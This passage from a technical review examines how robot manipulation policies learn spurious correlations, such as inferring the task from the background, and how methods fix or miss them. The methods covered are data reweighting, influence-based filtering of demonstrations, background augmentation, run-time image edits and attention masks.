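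Re-Mix was not designed to detect spurious correlations and could miss one in the example of the two kitchen walls. If each task always has its own wall, both policies can predict all the actions perfectly, so there is no lag for Re-Mix to correct. Reweighting the data also can't add the missing combinations of task and wall.

Reweighting can make use of exceptions only if they are in separate sub-datasets from the usual demonstrations. In the earlier example with ten exceptions, each wall has 45 demonstrations of its usual task and 5 of the other. Reweighting whole walls leaves that ratio unchanged. If each of the four combinations of wall and task has its own weight, the developer can break the link by weighting each exception nine times as heavily as a usual demonstration, but only if they already know about the walls. Re-Mix might not find those weights by itself, since a reference policy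 that also chose the task from the wall would fail on the same exceptions, and comparing against it would hide the problem.

The method can also favour unusual data. It raised the share of one small dataset, TOTO, from 3.4 to 16.3 per cent, which Hejna and colleagues attribute to TOTO's atypical distribution of actions. They note that such increases are not necessarily desirable.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

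Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, evaluate individual demonstrations by their effect on what the robot later does. They run a trained policy and record whether each trial succeeds (R = 1) or fails (R = −1). Influence functions, a way of estimating how a model would change if one training example had more weight, then show how far a demonstration ξ encouraged each action in the trial. Its score is

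Ψ(ξ) = average over trials of (R / H) × (total influence of ξ on the trial's actions)

where H is the length of the trial. A demonstration gains points for encouraging the actions in successful trials and loses points for encouraging those in failures. The developer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrains.

One test of CUPID on a real robot arm deliberately included a spurious correlation. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the training data, but horizontal pulls more often had a white background. Every test used a white background, and the original policy often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, which made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of 25 trials. After CUPID filtered the training data, success rose to 84 per cent because the filter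 removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background.

Demo-SCORE, an alternative to CUPID, learns to tell successful trials from failed ones by their appearance. It wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause of failure, because the background was white in both kinds of trial but only the failures had a book on top. CUPID avoided this mistake by tracing the wrong movement back to the demonstrations that had produced it.

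CUPID still depends on a test that exposes the shortcut. If Agia and colleagues had tested each movement only against its usual background, the policy would probably have succeeded and the misleading demonstrations would have scored well. The method also needs exceptions in the data. In the example with 45 and 5 demonstrations at each wall, balancing the set by deleting the surplus would leave only 20 of the 100 demonstrations, while recording 80 more exceptions would give a balanced set of 180.

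### What filtering and planning cost

Deleting data can remove useful variety along with the misleading examples. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration reduced success in one simulated task, while another task needed only about 15 per cent of its data. Similarly, if most videos of small kitchens come from one channel with a watermark, filtering out videos with logos would remove most of the small kitchens too.

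Nobody can list every nuisance signal in advance. Gao and colleagues' new kitchens differed from the original in lighting and surrounding objects, which they had not varied on purpose. They suspect that small uncontrolled differences are one reason the real robot needed the Bridge recordings but the simulated one did not. Choosing instructions at random during new recordings helps with signals nobody has listed, but it can't repair existing datasets.

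Homes also limit which tasks an owner can record in which rooms. Nobody can record bed-making in the kitchen or move the sink to the study, and a robot is right to expect dishes in one room and pillows in another. Within each room, though, the owner can record several tasks from the same viewpoints, which helped in Xing and colleagues' experiment with a third object. Varying the time of day is harder, because recordings of ordinary family life will keep tasks at their usual hours. Someone has to wash up in the morning and lay the table at night.

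## What do editing and masking images fix, and what do they miss?

A developer who can't record shelf tasks at the white wall can try editing copies of existing demonstrations to show them there. This kind of augmentation can supply pairings that nobody recorded and can repair old datasets. A second group of methods leaves the images unchanged and uses masks, which mark the relevant parts of an image, to change what the policy responds to.

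### One demonstration, edited

Take one recording of the kitchen arm putting a mug in the sink. A segmentation program first marks the pixels that show the arm, the mug and the sink. An image generator or a folder of pictures supplies a new background, and the program pastes the marked pixels on top. The instruction, the arm's recorded positions and its actions stay as they were. Yuan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEngine*, write each image as a robot region R, an object region O and a background B:

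(R, O, B) with action a → (R, O, B*) with action a

If R and O contain all the factors u that determine the correct action, the edit changes only the nuisance factors v, so the old action remains correct.

Whether the edit breaks a spurious correlation depends on which backgrounds the developer chooses and what they do with the originals. In the kitchen example, 50 sink demonstrations show the white wall and 50 shelf demonstrations show the tiles.

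| Training images | Tasks shown at the white wall |
|---|---|
| Originals only | Sink only |
| Originals, plus copies at the other wall | Sink and shelf equally |
| Originals, plus copies with random textures | Sink only |
| Copies with random textures only | None |

Swapping the walls makes the wall independent of the task. Random textures force the policy to use the instruction in half the images. This may be enough, but a policy that follows the wall whenever the wall is familiar would still fit the data.

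The new backgrounds must also be unrelated to the task. Yuan and colleagues draw scene descriptions at random, but their generator also uses the foreground to make the result physically plausible. If such a generator tended to put towels in bathrooms and mugs in kitchens, it would create a new spurious correlation.

### When the recorded action stops fitting

Editing fails when it changes something the arm has to respond to. If a generated table is higher than the real one, the arm's recorded path would pass through it. Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* that a mug with a different handle may need a different grasp. Pasting the arm onto a new table can also remove the arm's shadow, which might have helped the policy judge the gripper's height.

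In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a geometric error. They replayed demonstrations of seven LIBERO tasks and drew the target object 10 centimetres from its true place in the wrist camera's view, without changing the actions. Training on these images lowered Diffusion Policy's success rate by an average of 5.5 percentage points, although the size of the drop depended partly on one task.

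Colour errors were much less harmful. Recolouring the target independently in the two cameras, so that it could be red in one view and blue in the other, did not clearly reduce success compared with using the same colour in both. But when both views showed the target in the wrong place, success was 3.3 points lower if the two errors pointed in different directions than if they pointed the same way. Developers who edit several camera views should therefore worry more about object positions than about matching colours.

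*One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (2026) handles geometry differently by generating new actions along with the new views, so the original actions don't have to fit those views.

Some background details belong in u. For example, a demonstrator may reach for the burner knob because of the light on the kitchen's smoke alarm, which is only a few pixels on the wall. Replacing the wall in the image would remove the light, and the recorded action would then look arbitrary.

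### Textures and generated rooms

Two early systems used image generators mainly to change the robot's surroundings or the objects it handles. *GenAug* (2023) transferred demonstrated behaviour to scenes that looked different, but Teoh and colleagues note that it was limited to tabletops. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (2023) introduced ROSIE, which added new objects and containers to the RT-1 recordings. *ROSO* (2023) says that a language model wrote three prompts for each ROSIE edit: one to find the region to change, one to protect the robot arm passing through it, and one to describe the new contents.

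Teoh and colleagues instead recorded 50 demonstrations of each of eight tasks in front of a green screen, which a simple program can cut out by colour, and tested the policies in three unfamiliar scenes. Yuan and colleagues replaced the green screen with a segmentation model trained on 3,800 images of robots, with even the wires labelled. They recorded two tasks in one scene and tested the policies in six others. The table compares success rates in the new scenes.

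| Change to the training images | Teoh: eight tasks | Yuan: fold towel | Yuan: mouse on pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Small shifts or crops, colour changes | 70% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Random textures | 91% | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| Generated backgrounds | 77% | 62.5% | 18.8% |
| RoboEngine's generated backgrounds | Not tested | 68.7% | 43.7% |

Replacing the background clearly helped, but the two groups disagree about whether the new background should look real. Yuan and colleagues ran only 32 towel trials and 16 mouse trials per method, so RoboEngine's lead over random textures is a difference of two towel trials and three mouse trials. Teoh and colleagues ran far more trials. They also used wrist cameras, while Yuan and colleagues used one fixed camera. In the wrist-camera images, a generative method that worked without the green screen sometimes painted over the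 gripper.

Variety seems to matter more than realism. In a follow-up on two tasks, Teoh and colleagues raised the success rate from 48 to 65 per cent with plain colours and to 87 per cent with detailed textures. Pasting in a texture was also faster, taking 0.009 seconds per frame compared with 0.88 seconds for a generated background.

Newer work has made scenes faster to generate. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) generates one set of pictures of the surroundings and the work surface for each demonstration, then computes how they would look from each camera as the arm moves. On the same computers, it processed half an hour of recordings from four cameras in 0.47 hours, compared with 8.14 hours for RoboEngine.

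They fine-tuned π0.5 on three tasks and tested it on a real robot in the original setting, with extra objects on the table, and with a reflective steel surface instead of wood. A simple alternative, masked noise, distorted everything outside the robot and task objects. Each figure in the table comes from 150 trials.

| Training data | Original setting | Extra objects | Steel surface |
|---|---|---|---|
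| Real recordings | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half replaced with edited recordings | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| *Longer training:* | | | |
| Real plus Augmentron | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Real plus RoboEngine | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Real plus masked noise | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because both policies had the same amount of data and training. The gain was not uniform, since success at placing a cup on a saucer fell from 86 to 72 per cent in the original setting. In the longer runs, the Augmentron policy had more training data than the other two, so its lead may not come from better images. Masked noise did about as well as RoboEngine, or better, in every setting, which again suggests that realism is not essential.

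These experiments are good evidence that training with edited backgrounds prepares a robot for unfamiliar rooms. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts that reveal the task, because Teoh and colleagues and Tandon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, and Yuan and colleagues apparently did too. A policy trained on only one task could not have used the background to identify which task to do. The closest test of such shortcuts is still by Xing and colleagues, who added synthetic camera views and swapped objects.

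### Once per clip or once per frame

Augmentron keeps one background throughout a demonstration, whereas RoboEngine edits every frame separately. Either approach can break the link between background and task for a policy that processes one image at a time. Yuan and colleagues limited their policy to a single frame to suit RoboEngine's editing. A policy that compares several frames might detect motion less reliably when the background changes from frame to frame.

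The choice could matter much more for a world model. Suppose a developer films 193 equally long clips in one kitchen and trains a JEPA with 192 numbers in its latent representation. If the developer doesn't edit the clips, the training penalty against collapse rules out an encoder that represents only the wall.

Now the developer gives each clip its own background. With N equally common backgrounds, an encoder can assign each one a code of N − 1 uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 193 backgrounds, it can fill all 192 numbers this way and satisfy the VICReg penalties. The predictor can then copy its input, as with the four kitchens, so the editing has created a shortcut that was not in the original recordings.

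If the developer instead draws a random background for every frame, the current background gives no information about the next. The best prediction for each number is then its average, which gives a squared error of 1 per number, or 192 in total. Training then favours leaving the background out.

Redrawing the background in every frame may help a JEPA ignore it. This is an inference from the fixed-noise experiments, in which JEPAs ignored noise that changed in every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed. None of the augmentation studies above trained a world model. Redrawing the background would suit a JEPA better than a model that reconstructs pixels, which would have to predict each random background.

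### Editing what the robot sees while it works

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, edit the camera image during the task without changing the policy. Their method, BYOVLA, uses GPT-4o to identify irrelevant objects and surfaces. It then disturbs each region and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes. If the change exceeds 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background, BYOVLA removes the object or recolours the surface.

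Extra objects cut the success rate of Octo, a small VLA model, by 40 per cent, and BYOVLA restored it to about its original 67 per cent. OpenVLA succeeded in every trial in the plain scene. Distractions also cut its success rate by 40 per cent, and BYOVLA recovered roughly half of that loss. Most of these results come from 15 trials per condition.

Removing every irrelevant part of the image worked less well for Octo than removing only the irrelevant parts that affected its actions. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo had learned from cluttered scenes, so a counter without clutter was unfamiliar too.

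Policy Contrastive Decoding, by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, runs the policy twice, once on the camera image o and once on a copy ô from which a program has erased the target objects. It then combines the two sets of action probabilities:

π*(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α

The instruction is the same in both runs. An action gains probability if it is more likely when the object is visible, and α sets the strength of this effect.

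Suppose the mug has moved, and the kitchen arm has a 0.4 probability of reaching for it and a 0.6 probability of reaching for its usual spot. With the mug erased from the image, these become 0.1 and 0.9. For α = 1, the new weights are 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 and 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4, so the arm reaches for the mug with probability 0.8. For α = 0.2, that probability is only 0.49. Wu and colleagues got their best results with α = 1 for Octo, 0.8 for OpenVLA and 0.2 for π0.

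Across nine simulated tasks, the method raised the success rate from 16.8 to 25.3 per cent for OpenVLA, from 13.8 to 17.9 per cent for Octo and from 63.9 to 69.6 per cent for π0. On a real arm, it slightly more than doubled π0's average success rate over six tasks, although in the hardest task successes rose only from one in 20 to two in 20.

Wu and colleagues moved a patch of light and, separately, a drawer handle to show that policies depend on the background. OpenVLA's performance at predicting actions fell by 36 per cent when the light was moved and by 32 per cent when the handle was moved. Neither drop proves that the policy had learned a spurious correlation, because it may have done worse only because the altered scenes were unfamiliar, and a handle is not clearly part of the background.

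The formula also fails when the policy ignores the object completely, because the two sets of probabilities are then identical and the correction does nothing. For example, a policy that chose between sink and shelf only by the wall would still take the mug to the wrong place.

### Training attention with masks

Attention is the set of weights a network uses to combine information from different patches of an image. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, train a small network on human-labelled examples to mark the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction. While fine-tuning a policy, they add a penalty for attention that differs from this mask:

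L = ‖ā / Σā − w / Σw‖²

Here ā lists the policy's average attention to each patch and w lists the mask's values. If a policy attends equally to four patches and only the first two matter, the penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The mask network is not needed after training.

Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 on five real tasks, with 30 trials per condition. The penalty raised average success from 60 to 69 per cent in the training scene and from 27 to 53 per cent in altered scenes. The altered scenes had unused furniture parts, socks on the table or an open cabinet door, so the result does not directly cover new walls or camera positions.

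The overlap between attention and human-labelled masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in simulation, so the penalty worked as intended. However, the policy may still have used the background, because vision networks mix information between patches, and the features at the mug's position may contain information about the wall.

In *GuidedVLA*, Jia, Yang and colleagues guide only some of the attention heads in the part of π0 that produces actions. One group must attend to the relevant object, another must identify the current stage of the task, and a third receives depth information. The loss for the first group is −log m, where m is the share of attention on the object. They raised m from 8.1 to 84.0 per cent, which lowers this loss from about 2.5 to 0.17.

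On LIBERO-Plus, success rose from 68.2 to 75.4 per cent overall and from 82.8 to 89.0 per cent with new backgrounds. In 120 real trials per condition, it rose from 55.8 to 75.8 per cent in familiar scenes, from 44.2 to 67.5 per cent with distracting objects and from 57.5 to 79.2 per cent under different lighting. The gains are nearly the same in all three settings, so the guidance may have improved the policy in general without specifically removing shortcuts. Jia and colleagues say that ordinary VLA models rely on background textures and camera artefacts, but they support this with attention maps, which are weaker evidence than an intervention.

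The four methods put their costs in different places.

| Method | What it needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| BYOVLA | Irrelevant regions | Up to 3 seconds for GPT-4o, about 2 more for testing and editing |
| Policy Contrastive Decoding | Target objects | For π0, 1.09 seconds per step instead of 0.66 |
| Artificial Foveated Perception | Relevant regions | Human labels and extra training, nothing at run time |
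| GuidedVLA | Objects and task stages | About 4 minutes of labelling per 50 demonstrations, plus a depth network |

### Who decides what matters?

All these methods assume that a person or a model can separate u from v in the image. But GPT-4o often overlooked the lids on the stove, which Hancock and colleagues suspect is one reason OpenVLA did not fully recover. When Wu and colleagues left 60 per cent of the target's pixels visible in the erased copy, OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a can fell from 40 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent it achieved without the method.

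A person and a detection program can also mark different areas, both reasonable. When the target is a drawer, a person marks the drawer, but the detector used by Wu and colleagues tends to mark the whole cabinet. For closing drawers, the detector's marking worked better than a box drawn by a person with OpenVLA (73.3 per cent against 63.7) but worse with Octo (21.0 against 27.0). Octo did better still with no correction, at 31.0 per cent.

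Masking mistakes can be especially harmful when the robot depends on the mask while it works. Teoh and colleagues used a learned mask to black out the background during the task. The success rate was 58 per cent, barely more than the 55 per cent without augmentation, because the mask often failed in new scenes.

The objects relevant to a task can also change while it is under way. One of the examples Hancock and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists the wall, counter, stove and sink as irrelevant to picking up a tomato. That is reasonable, but the stove would become relevant if it caught fire. In their experiments, they asked GPT-4o only once, at the start, and they note that moving scenes would need repeated checks.

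### Signals that survive the edit

Even a perfect mask keeps any misleading signal inside it. If the gripper has a light that comes on when it closes, background replacement preserves the light in every copy, and a mask that includes the gripper directs attention to the light. Policy Contrastive Decoding might reduce the light's influence, since the light stays visible when the target is removed from the image, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

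Editing the background also leaves each object's position unchanged. If a bottle of salad dressing stands in the same spot in every recording, it will still be there after the wall behind it is replaced, so a policy can keep reaching for that spot without locating the bottle. Preventing this requires recordings with the bottle in other places, or edits that move the bottle and change the recorded action to match.

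Colour is easier to vary. Teoh and colleagues trained a policy to pick up a green cup and used the same colour-keying method to give the cup random textures. The policy became less dependent on the cup's appearance. Its success rate rose from 0 to 84 per cent with a soft toy and from 0 to 32 per cent with cubes, but fell from 95 to 83 per cent with other cups.

Background edits can also miss daylight. If the owner records sink tasks in the morning and shelf tasks in the evening, replacing the wall removes the window but leaves the morning light on the arm and the mug. Random changes in brightness and colour, the easiest form of augmentation to apply, might help more here than replacing the background.

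Editing the background of an image does not change how much time has passed, so a policy with time stamps in its memory would receive the same stamps whatever background it saw. Pauses also misled the policy that Zhang and An trained without time stamps, and their event-based memory addressed that problem more directly than edited images could.

Suppose every demonstration reaches the second stage of a task after about ten seconds. A policy that tracks elapsed time in its memory could then predict stage labels, like those in GuidedVLA, from the time alone, so training on them might not teach it to track its progress through the task.
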